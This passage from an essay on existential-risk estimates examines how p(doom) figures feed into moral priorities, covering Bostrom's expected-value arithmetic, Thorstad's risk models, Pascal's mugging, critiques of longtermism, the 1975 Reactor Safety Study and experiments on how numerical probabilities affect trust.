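Dressel observes that the scientists in Rudner's atomic bomb example didn't impose their values on anybody by wanting to avoid a runaway chain reaction, because nobody could have wanted one. Whether to build the bomb at all was much more controversial. Similarly, hardly anyone disputes that extinction from AI would be terrible. People disagree far more about how much would be lost by delaying or restricting the technology if the danger turned out not to be real, and a p(doom) contains no information about that.

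## How a probability is turned into a moral priority

People who set priorities by expected value multiply the reduction in risk from an action by the loss humanity would suffer in the catastrophe, then compare the result with the good that the same effort could do elsewhere. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed how much can depend on the size of the loss by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. Parfit saw a much bigger difference between the two wars, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and only the second war would end human history. Bostrom quotes the passage in his 2013 paper and tries to quantify the difference.

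### The moral inputs

In Bostrom's most cautious case, a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each of them lives for about a century. That makes $10^{16}$ future lives, or ten thousand trillion. Treating their absence as a loss of the same size requires four moral assumptions:

- Possible people count as much as existing ones. If only people now alive count, the number falls from $10^{16}$ to about eight billion.
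- Lives add up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. Someone who cares about the average quality of life would see no gain in having more people at the same level.
- Later lives count as much as present ones. At a discount rate of just 1% a year, all $10^{16}$ lives together would count for about as much as a billion lives today.
- A tiny chance of a vast benefit counts in strict proportion, so a one in a trillion chance of saving a trillion lives is as good as saving one life for certain.

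Bostrom states the first three openly and says he is keeping to the simplest case, without trying to settle which moral theory is right. He deals with the fourth in an endnote, where he mentions "important unresolved issues" about infinite values and extremely small chances.

### Counting only people now alive

The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes a much more modest calculation. In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. He soon founded an institute to bring other mathematicians into the subject. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the institute's advisory panel even though he doesn't know how worried to be. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives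 saved would be over eight million.

Multiplying 0.001 by a world population of a little over eight billion gives about eight million expected lives saved. This is correct only if the 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If the risk is 10% and is reduced by a thousandth of that, the result is about 800,000 expected lives instead. The calculation also depends on extinction being fairly close, because preventing it would not save people who would have died of old age first. Otherwise it needs little more than the assumption that deaths are bad and can be added up, which health ministries also routinely make.

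To see what the eight million might be worth, one can use a figure from Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He cites an estimate by GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price eight million lives would cost $40 billion. So anyone who could cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point for less than $40 billion would do better than the bed nets, without counting a single future person. (This is rough, because malaria mostly kills small children, who have more years to lose than the average person, and no charity could spend $40 billion on nets at a constant price.)

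The weak point is the 0.1%, which Gowers introduces with an "if" and without evidence that mathematicians could achieve it. By Gowers's account, Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow down AI would probably do far more.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom intends his argument to work even if people can barely reduce existential risk. He first considers reducing it by a millionth of a percentage point, or $10^{-8}$. Multiplying this by $10^{16}$ lives gives $10^8$ lives, and he correctly concludes that the reduction is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

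He then allows for descendants who settle other star systems and run as software. According to his endnotes, advanced computers around a single star could perform $10^{42}$ operations per second, and a human brain needs about $10^{17}$, so each star could support $10^{25}$ minds. A star lasts five billion years on average, and his other figures imply that around $10^{19}$ stars are within reach. Multiplying these gives roughly $10^{54}$ years of human-like experience, or $10^{52}$ lives of a century each.

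Bostrom gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, and supposes that somebody reduces existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point", which is $10^{-20}$. The expected gain is therefore

$$10^{52} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-20} = 10^{30} \text{ lives.}$$

The paper, however, gives the answer as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or $10^{11} \times 10^{9} = 10^{20}$, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. Readers of an online forum for effective altruists noticed the discrepancy in a thread called *help me understand this expected value calculation*. One of them wondered whether Bostrom had used the old British billion, which is a million million. That wouldn't resolve the discrepancy, because the inputs would then give $10^{24}$ lives and the printed answer would be $10^{26}$.

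The same passage seems to contain another slip. Bostrom equates the $10^{54}$ years of experience with $10^{71}$ computer operations, but at $10^{17}$ operations per second that much experience would take about $3 \times 10^{78}$. The second figure is larger by a factor of about $3 \times 10^7$, the number of seconds in a year, so he probably multiplied a rate per second by a number of years.

Neither error affects Bostrom's conclusion that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk could be worth more than saving a billion people. He assumes a future so large that the value of reducing the risk is overwhelming even when the figures are wrong by a factor of ten billion. The calculation includes only the reduction in risk, so the result is the same whether the risk itself is one in six or one in a million.

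### Why a high risk does not make the priority higher

In his calculations, Bostrom treats the whole future as secure once humanity has avoided the catastrophe. If later centuries are just as dangerous, preventing extinction now may only postpone it. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out the consequences with a simple model from Ord.

Suppose that every century of human life has the same value $v$, that humanity has the same probability $r$ of dying out in each century, and that a century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving the first $i$ centuries is $(1-r)^i$, so the expected value of the future is

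$$V = v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

With a 20% risk per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people do something that cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century becomes $1-(1-f)r$. For each later century it is still $1-r$. The future is now worth

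$$V' = v\,[1-(1-f)r]\,[1 + (1-r) + (1-r)^2 + \dots] = v\,\frac{1-(1-f)r}{r}$$

and the gain is

$$V' - V = v\,\frac{(1 - r + fr) - (1-r)}{r} = fv.$$

The risk $r$ cancels out because the action removes a probability $fr$ of extinction, and this century and everything after it are worth $v/r$ if humanity gets through this century, so the action is worth $fv$. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove but reduces the value of the future in the same proportion. Halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points and protects a future worth five centuries, while halving a 2% risk removes one point and protects a future worth fifty, so each is worth half a century. Even removing this century's risk altogether is worth only $v$.

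A reduction of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. A cut of a tenth of a point is worth 50 years when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only six months when it is 20%. In Bostrom's cautious case, each century contains a billion lives. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, his reduction of $10^{-8}$, applied to this century alone, would therefore save about 50 expected lives instead of 100 million.

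Thorstad tries several changes to the model. In these versions, reducing risk can have astronomical value, but only for people who think the risk is low. Suppose the value of each century grows as the square of time. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 50,000 times as much as the present century if the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5 times as much if it is 20%. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, which nobody knows how to do, is worth just over half as much as the present century if the risk starts at 20%.

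Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. On one of their three estimates of how often such catastrophes would happen, each year of life saved would cost $18 to $50. Thorstad points out that humanity could survive a plague and still die out from something else. If the total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, and if the money reduces the danger only in this century, to between $35,000 and $100,000. His benchmark for the best work in global health is about $100 per year of life. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so the programme might still pass their test of value for money, but it would not be an overriding moral priority.

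### If the danger will soon pass

The result changes a lot if the present danger is temporary. Many people who give high estimates believe in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils: humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself but not yet wise enough to avoid doing so, and will be much safer if it gets through this period. Suppose that the dangerous period lasts $N$ centuries, including this one, with risk $r$ in each, and that the risk then falls permanently to a much lower level $q$. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is now worth

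$$fv\,[1-(1-r)^N] + fr\,(1-r)^{N-1} \times v\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

The first term, for what people gain during the dangerous period, is always less than $v$. The second is the chance that the action saves humanity this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future that follows. Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% cut when the present risk is 20% per century:

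| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long life is likely afterwards, the person should put a lot of effort into surviving. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

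If the danger is temporary, a higher risk figure can strengthen the case for reducing it. Suppose the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01%. The 10% cut is then worth about 20 centuries to someone who puts the present risk at 2%, and 160 to someone who puts it at 20%. But if the danger lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth about 7.5 centuries to the first person and a tenth of a century to the second. So the same p(doom) can be a reason for more effort or for less, depending on how long the danger is expected to last, and hardly anyone who gives a p(doom) states that forecast.

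The evidence for that forecast is thin. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity, but Thorstad replies that Ord doesn't explain why it would, or how this would make the risk fall so far. Others expect settling space to make humanity safer. It would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only about one in 10,000 this century, and a few colonists on Mars would probably not stop a machine that had taken over the Earth. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more carefully that as societies grow richer, further consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so if they allocate their resources well they will spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available, but he objects that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from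 consumption, whereas most people who fear extinction blame new technology, and that countries tend to spend too little on safety when most of the benefit goes to others.

He leaves out the argument that bears most directly on AI because he thinks it needs more space than a paper allows. The argument is that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for instance by helping a single authority manage every other risk. Bostrom gives similar reasons for expecting safety after technological maturity: few dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and people could take advice from superintelligent machines. Someone who believes this can consistently hold that the risk from AI is high and that reducing it has enormous value. But they must then also forecast that risk will stay low for thousands of centuries, and there is even less evidence for that than for the forecast of high risk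 from AI.

### Fanaticism and the mugger

Even with a safe future ahead, many people think it is wrong to give up a large and certain good for a minute chance of a vast one. Philosophers call the willingness to do this, however small the chance, fanaticism. The best-known example against it is Bostrom's own. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), whose title comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth. The offer is therefore worth a hundred happy days to Pascal, and the money in the wallet is worth one, so he hands it over. If he had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more.

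This trick also works without magic on someone who accepts Bostrom's sums. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that buying him a pint of beer will save humanity. The stranger says the brewery also makes vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish one against a coming plague. Pascal's descendant gives the story a one in a quadrillion chance of being true. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, the pint would save ten expected lives. He objects that humanity will probably die out later anyway, and the stranger replies that even a hundredth of ten lives is a great deal for £2.

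Thorstad's model is a better defence. With a constant 20% risk per century, spending £2 on the pint would buy about four hours of expected life, while spending it elsewhere at $100 per year of life would buy more than a week. But this defence works only for people who think humanity will always be in danger, and a stranger who promised to end all danger permanently could revive the argument. Balfour's example also raises a more general problem, because any action, even choosing which shop to drive to, might have some tiny effect on the chance of extinction. If the stakes are large enough, those effects outweigh everything else about the choice, and nobody can work out what they are.

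One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, and another is to cap the value of any outcome. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that avoiding fanaticism creates worse problems. Imagine a long series of gambles, in which each step slightly lowers the chance of winning but greatly increases the prize. Each step looks like an improvement, but the last gamble offers only a tiny chance of a vast prize, so anyone who rejects it must refuse an attractive trade somewhere along the way. Some people who avoid fanaticism must also let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson also doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million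 chance.

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, suggests a different test. Suppose a warlord asks for some pocket change and promises in return to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. This is extremely unlikely but consistent with how we think the world works, and Kaczmarek would pay. He thinks one may ignore the mugger because the mugger's promise could be true only if the world were utterly unlike what we believe. The distinction seems sensible, but it won't settle much about AI. Some people regard a machine takeover as science fiction and others as a natural result of present research, so they will disagree about whether they may ignore it.

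Tarsney (2023) explains in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that ordinary arguments about existential risk may not involve tiny probabilities. A voter's candidate already has a fair chance of winning, and voting raises that chance very slightly. Similarly, someone working on AI safety might reduce a risk of 10% to 9.9999%. Catastrophe and survival both have substantial probabilities whatever that person does, so ignoring outcomes with tiny probabilities would not change the assessment of their work.

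Tarsney agrees that Bostrom's calculation, which uses a reduction of $10^{-20}$, will still strike many people as fanatical. However, he proves that nobody can always avoid such trades without giving up at least one of three very plausible principles. Two of these are that preferences should not run in a circle and that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. He concludes that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive may reasonably have no settled preference in these cases. This does not affect Gowers's argument, since a tenth of a percentage point is small but not minute, but it means that reason may not require an answer in Bostrom's case.

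### Objections to the calculation itself

The critics discussed so far accept that a sum of this kind should be done and disagree about what to put in it. The moral philosopher Alice Crary rejects doing the sum at all. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* criticises the view that improving the very long-term future is a leading moral priority, or the leading one. She argues that adding up the wellbeing of people across millions of years requires looking at them from an abstract "point of view of the universe", from which nobody can see injustice. Understanding a racist institution, for instance, requires knowing its history and how it works, which a total of wellbeing leaves out. She also thinks there is no coherent abstract question about whether creating more happy people makes the world better. If she is right, Bostrom's first assumption is neither true nor false, and the sum has no basis.

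Crary adds that the calculation leads people to neglect present suffering. Ord and his colleague William MacAskill rank climate change below AI and engineered diseases because it is unlikely to kill everyone. Yet it is already killing people and driving them from their homes, many of them from groups that have long been mistreated. And if a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth more than a billion lives, achieving it could seem to justify almost anything, including policies that kill millions. Crary acknowledges that many longtermists oppose such policies, but says their theory offers few safeguards against them.

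Her last point is a strong objection to using expected value as the only rule. It is a weaker objection to using expected value alongside other rules, because someone can spend heavily on preventing extinction and still refuse to violate people's rights. Bostrom's own principle is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, but he calls it a rule of thumb without "absolute validity". He also warns that governments could use speculative dangers as an excuse for aggression or oppressive security measures, which might increase the overall risk. This warning is prudent, but his reason for opposing oppression here is still its effect on the overall risk.

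Someone can accept the arithmetic and still make the claim about neglect. Peter Singer, whose utilitarian ethics inspired effective altruism, also wants more attention to present suffering. He argues that if we do live at a turning point in history, helping people out of poverty is about as likely to improve the outcome as almost anything else, and that if we don't, it will still have done good. Crary thinks Singer's approach has the same fault as the longtermists', because it measures wellbeing in the same detached way.

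People who defend risk estimates because they are easier to challenge than vague words can defend a written calculation on the same grounds, and much of the criticism supports them. Forum readers could correct Bostrom's multiplication because he had printed the inputs, and Crary could attack his assumption about possible people because he had stated it. But Bostrom did not state his assumption that humanity will be safe for a billion years after escaping the present danger, so readers had to notice the omission themselves. That assumption affects the result more than any of the numbers in the calculation.

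The other reply is that people can care about extinction without being utilitarians, and Bostrom gives several reasons why they might. The philosopher Robert Adams sees the future of humanity as a project shared across generations, which includes the search for justice and knowledge and parents' hopes for their children. We may also have a duty to our ancestors to pass on what they left us. Extinction would frustrate many of people's strongest preferences, and Bostrom thinks most people would support efforts to prevent it after informed discussion. He also cites a dissenting view from James Lenman, who argues that it hardly matters when humanity dies out as long as this doesn't happen too soon.

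Cremer and Kemp accept that such reasons explain why people with different moral theories should be concerned about extinction, but deny that these reasons support strong longtermism, the view that the best choice today is often whichever has the best expected effects on the far future. They seem to be right, because none of the reasons gives us a quantity to multiply by a probability. A duty to pass on an inheritance does not become $10^{36}$ times stronger if there could be $10^{52}$ heirs instead of $10^{16}$. People who care about extinction for these reasons still need another way to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Counting the lives of people now alive, as Gowers does, may be enough.

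## Why people trust numbers: history and experiments

Cremer and Kemp's objection to figures such as Ord's one in six depends on their belief that readers will take a number as a sign of scientific credibility, whatever its basis. The historian Theodore Porter offers one explanation of how numbers might have gained this credibility. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argued that officials and experts turn to rules of calculation when outsiders distrust them, because such rules seem to remove personal discretion.

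Suppose an official approves a dam because it seems worth building. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the official has excellent judgement or stands to profit from the dam. If the official has to add up costs and benefits by a fixed rule, the decision seems to come from the rule, and anyone else who applied it should get the same answer. People then have less need to trust the official. Experts whose judgement everyone accepts therefore have much less reason to calculate, so when experts rely on numbers, it can be a sign that their authority is weak.

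The rule only seems to remove discretion, because somebody still has to choose it and decide what to put into it. An attempt in the 1970s to calculate the risk of nuclear accidents is a good test of Porter's account, because outsiders distrusted the agency that began it and independent experts later examined the calculation in detail.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. It had long relied on engineers' judgement, requiring cautious designs with several layers of protection. In 1957 a government laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. According to Wellock (2021), *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know it exactly.

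Attempts in the 1960s to calculate the probability of a major reactor accident went badly. One contractor estimated at most one such accident per 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a country with 1,000 reactors. A second method gave a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The commission's staff thought these estimates were useless, and the commission did not publish them.

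By the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission could no longer expect others to accept its assurances about reactor safety. A federal court ordered it to consider a wider range of hazards. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted more than the commission's judgement to support the claim that the worst accidents were too unlikely to matter. Opponents at public hearings accused the commission of stifling a member of its own staff, and even its allies in Congress talked of breaking it up. In March 1972 the commission asked an outsider, Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a study of accident risks. Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who met Rasmussen to plan the study, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

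This is very close to what Porter describes, though the engineers also had a technical reason to calculate. Until 1966 they had assumed that the containment building would hold in any accident. They then realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through it, so they could no longer say that the worst accident would do no harm outside the plant. They had to say that such an accident was extremely improbable, and they would have needed a number for that even if everyone had trusted them. The unpublished estimates also show that a rule for calculating removes little of an official's discretion if the official can withhold an unwelcome answer.

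Rasmussen's study took three years, about 60 people and $4 million. Nobody had ever seen the fuel melt in a large commercial reactor of the type he studied, so his team used fault trees to work out how failures of valves, pumps and power supplies could combine to melt it. Suppose a reactor has two pumps and is safe if either works, and each pump fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in every million times. But if a fire disables both pumps once in every 10,000 times, both will fail about 100 times as often. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and it is easy to miss.

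Small probabilities of this kind had already caused arguments. General Electric, which built reactors, had put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in three countries put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Hanauer told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

### The comparison with hurricanes and cars

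The study came out in October 1975, after a new regulator had replaced the old commission. In the executive summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), Rasmussen's team compared the danger from reactors with dangers that readers already knew. Their list included these:

| Cause of death | One person's chance in a year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Falls | 1 in 10,000 |
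| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Hurricanes | 1 in 2,500,000 |
| Accidents at 100 nuclear reactors | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

The figures for cars and lightning came from counts of deaths in 1969, while the figure for reactors came from the fault trees and a model of how radiation would spread and whom it would harm. As in Ord's table, the column does not show this difference.

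Rasmussen's team wrote that they had made "no judgment on the acceptability of nuclear risks" and that a broader part of society should make it. This nominally follows Jeffrey's division of labour between scientists and the people who decide. But the comparison with hurricanes strongly influences the decision, because a reader who lives with the danger of hurricanes will naturally conclude that a danger 2,000 times smaller is acceptable. That conclusion also assumes that risks of equal size are equally acceptable, which many people reject when somebody else imposes the risk.

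The team also had to choose which harms to compare, and counted only deaths soon after an accident because they had no figures for the delayed effects of other kinds of disaster. They discussed cancers and genetic damage separately, predicting that even a large accident would raise the normal rates so little that doctors would have difficulty detecting the increase. Leaving these harms out of the comparison was sensible given the missing figures, but it favoured reactors, since delayed cancers are one of the main things people fear from radiation. The team could calculate the chance of a core melting, however uncertainly, but they had to use judgement to choose hurricanes and early deaths for the comparison, as would anyone deciding whether a smaller risk was small enough.

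### The Lewis review and the withdrawal

Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary, so the regulator appointed seven experts to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. They included critics and defenders of the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method but criticised much of what Rasmussen's team had done with it. The reviewers could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. Common cause failures could have made them too low, while operators' ability to improvise in an emergency could have made them too high. But the reviewers were certain that the margins of error, which the summary gave as a factor of five in either direction, were much too narrow.

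The seven specialists also found it very hard to follow any calculation through the study. In Porter's account, the point of a public rule is that a suspicious outsider can check the result. If even specialists struggle to trace a figure, an outsider has to trust it as much as an expert's unsupported word.

Lewis and colleagues did not object to personal judgement in itself. They noted that racecourse odds express the opinions of experienced people and agree remarkably well with the results over many races. Where data were poor, they recommended using the method to find out how accidents might develop and stating the limits of knowledge "without pressure to quantify" what nobody could quantify. They also thought the government should assess the risks of other ways of generating electricity. That comparison would surely be more useful to someone deciding whether to build a reactor than a comparison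 with hurricanes.

They criticized the executive summary most harshly, which the public and policymakers read far more than the rest. They called it a poor description of the study and said people had misused the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable. Lewis told the regulator that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and that nobody should have attached it to the study.

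In January 1979 the regulator's chairman sent Congress a statement accepting these findings (Hendrie, 1979). The regulator withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. When the study was published, it had called that estimate "objective and meaningful" and repeated the figure of one in five billion in a press release. It now required its staff to send the Lewis report with every copy of the study. But it also wanted them to use probabilistic methods more widely wherever the data were good enough.

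The public heard a simpler account of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's position. In a television broadcast that month, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, the presenter said that the Commission had withdrawn its endorsement of the 1975 report and that opponents of nuclear power had received a psychological boost. The Commission had to explain to one correspondent that it had not withdrawn its endorsement of the report as a whole.

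Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Wellock writes that the study had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident, and that its reputation recovered. Lewis and colleagues had already complained that the regulator was neglecting the study's findings about small leaks and human error. The study had been most useful for comparing one path to disaster with another, which did not require the total to be right.

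Trusting the ranking while ignoring the totals is harder to justify for Ord's table than for Rasmussen's estimates. Rasmussen's team compared accidents within one kind of machine, using one method and much the same data on its parts. Ord's entries for asteroids and AI have no such common basis, so errors in one entry give no reason to expect similar errors in the other.

### Personal judgements in the form of numbers

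Porter's account fits part of what people do in existential risk research. The field is young, and many outsiders suspect it is science fiction. The disease specialists David Manheim interviewed, for instance, feared for their reputations. Someone in this position has an obvious motive to make a warning sound like engineering.

The rest of Porter's account fits less well, because most of these figures don't come from a rule. Someone else who followed Ord's procedure for AI would multiply two guesses of their own and get a different answer. A person who calls their p(doom) "my credence" is openly using the personal discretion that Porter's officials wanted to hide. Forecasters also use numbers for a reason that has little to do with removing discretion. They want others to be able to score their judgement, at least on questions that will have an answer.

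Some work in the field comes closer to Porter's model. Other people can work through Carlsmith's six steps and Bostrom's expected value calculation using their own numbers. A foundation that has to justify its grants might well prefer to cite such a calculation rather than say that it trusts somebody's judgement.

Porter's account may therefore explain the audience better than it explains the forecasters. People have good reason to trust many numbers from actuaries, engineers and statisticians, because those numbers often rest on records and tested methods. They may extend this trust to a figure that only looks similar. The history of one reactor study can't show that they do, because it has no comparison group of people who read the same conclusions in words.

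### Precision, words and credibility

Nobody appears to have run the obvious experiment, which would give some people a warning of "a 10% chance" of human extinction and others the same warning in words, then ask both groups how scientific and convincing they found it. The closest experiments use prices, shares, hotels and official statistics, and most of them test only one part of Cremer and Kemp's premise.

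Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues tested whether people treat precision as a sign of confidence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, they showed volunteers other people's supposed answers to geography questions. Volunteers thought that someone who answered "20.85 miles" was more confident than someone who answered "21 miles". In a second study, volunteers played a price-estimating game and preferred help from people who had suggested precise prices, such as $63, rather than round ones, such as $60.

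Everyone in these studies saw numbers, so the results concern the effect of extra digits, not the choice between numbers and words. They suggest that false precision can make a claim more convincing. But most well-known estimates of existential risk are round numbers. If the effect carries over, "one in six" should sound less confident than "16.7%", and the superforecasters' 0.38% might sound more exact than is justified for a median of very uncertain guesses.

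In *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, Jenkins and colleagues compared forecasts given in words, in numbers and in a mixture of the two. People judged a forecaster's credibility before and after a forecast seemed to go wrong, for instance because an event happened that the forecaster had called unlikely. Beforehand, the format made no difference. Afterwards, forecasters who had given a low probability as a number kept more credibility than those who had used words or a mixture, but the format still made no difference for high probabilities.

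The first result is more relevant, because people who read about the probability of extinction never know the outcome. This result counts against the idea that a number automatically makes a speaker more credible. But it is not strong evidence, since people who have read only a few lines about an imaginary forecaster may have little basis for any opinion.

Jenkins and colleagues had studied only forecasts that turned out wrong, so two psychologists ran experiments that also included correct ones. The participants, 258 in the first experiment and 601 in the second, were from the United States and Canada. They imagined that a financial adviser had told them how likely a share was to rise substantially, either in words ("unlikely" or "likely") or as a percentage. They then learned that following the forecast had made them richer or poorer, and they rated the adviser.

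| Forecast | Outcome | More credible format | Effect in first experiment | Effect in second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability | Forecast seemed wrong | Number | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Low probability | Forecast seemed right | Words | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| High probability | Either | No significant difference | – | – |

The effects are in units called $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The advantage of numbers was therefore large in one situation, reversed in another and absent in the rest.

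The psychologists' explanation is that words hint at what to do. "The share is unlikely to rise" draws attention to the share not rising and sounds like advice not to buy it. "The share has a 25% chance of rising" draws attention to the rise, even though the probability is low, so people are less sure what the adviser is recommending. An adviser who gives a clear hint gets more credit if the advice was good and more blame if it was bad. In the second experiment, people found that words made the recommendation clearer than the probability, while numbers did the opposite. For low-probability forecasts, these differences were medium-sized ($d$ = 0.46 for words and 0.48 for numbers).

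This result favours people who publish numerical risk estimates, because a low number seems to state a probability with less of a recommendation than a word does. "Human extinction this century is unlikely" suggests no need to worry, while "there is a 10% chance of human extinction this century" suggests a danger. Neither sentence is neutral, but the word gives the stronger hint. Cremer and Kemp worry that numbers hide moral preferences, but these experiments suggest that adjectives can also push readers towards a decision.

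The participants' translations also support Ord's complaint about words. On average they thought "unlikely" meant 48%, and their answers varied widely. Some of them may have misread the question, since the average is so close to one half. Even so, anyone writing a warning would be unwise to assume that readers give the word its intended meaning.

### Admitting uncertainty

A forecaster who admits doubt might lose readers' trust or gain too much of it. The journalist Ezra Klein has worried about writers who put "60%" at the top of thousands of words of forceful argument, because readers might conclude that such a careful person must be right. Many scientists fear the opposite, that people will mistake admitted uncertainty for incompetence.

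*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. In the first experiment, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

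In the pooled results of the four online experiments, a range slightly lowered people's trust in the number ($d = 0.15$) and did not significantly change their trust in the source. Stating the uncertainty in words lowered trust in the number much more ($d = 0.55$), and trust in the source a little ($d = 0.21$). On the BBC site, some readers saw unemployment reported as an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", while others saw only 3.9%. Those who saw the range thought the figure a little less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much.

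A later pair of studies, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, confirmed that admitting uncertainty in vague words lowers trust in the information more than giving a range does. The vague wording had an inconsistent effect on trust in the source. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) describe the evidence as mixed on whether people follow advice that comes with a range.

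These results give researchers little reason to hide a range for fear of losing their audience, but they also give less reason to expect that publishing the range will make readers cautious enough. In van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. In the third, people who read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, trusted the number about as much as people who saw no range. Adding only the word "estimated" did not even make people think the number was less certain.

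All of these texts described the present or the past, and their numbers came from statisticians' measurements. People may respond differently to a forecast of an unprecedented event. If they don't, many will remember Ord's 10% and give little thought to how wrong he thought it might be.

### The extra weight of a quantified feature

A number can influence a decision even if it doesn't make the person citing it more credible. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments in which more than 23,000 participants chose between options that each had an advantage, such as a cheaper hotel and one with a better rating. The researchers randomly varied which feature they gave as a number and which they gave as a picture or in words. When the rating was a number and the price was a row of cash symbols, 51.6% of people chose the better-rated, more expensive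 hotel, compared with 33.0% when the price was the number.

In the experiment most similar to judging risk estimates, two thousand people used probabilities to choose which of two employees to promote. One employee was more likely to advance in the company, and the other was more likely to stay. The researchers told everyone what the probability words meant, for example that "almost certain" meant 95%, so all groups had the same information.

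| Feature given as a number | Chose the employee more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Chance of advancing only | 44.2% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Chance of staying only | 21.8% |

The choices of the two middle groups did not differ significantly. People chose differently when only one of the two features was a number. This also happened when real money was at stake, and in one experiment participants earned about 6% less when the less useful of two test scores was given as a number.

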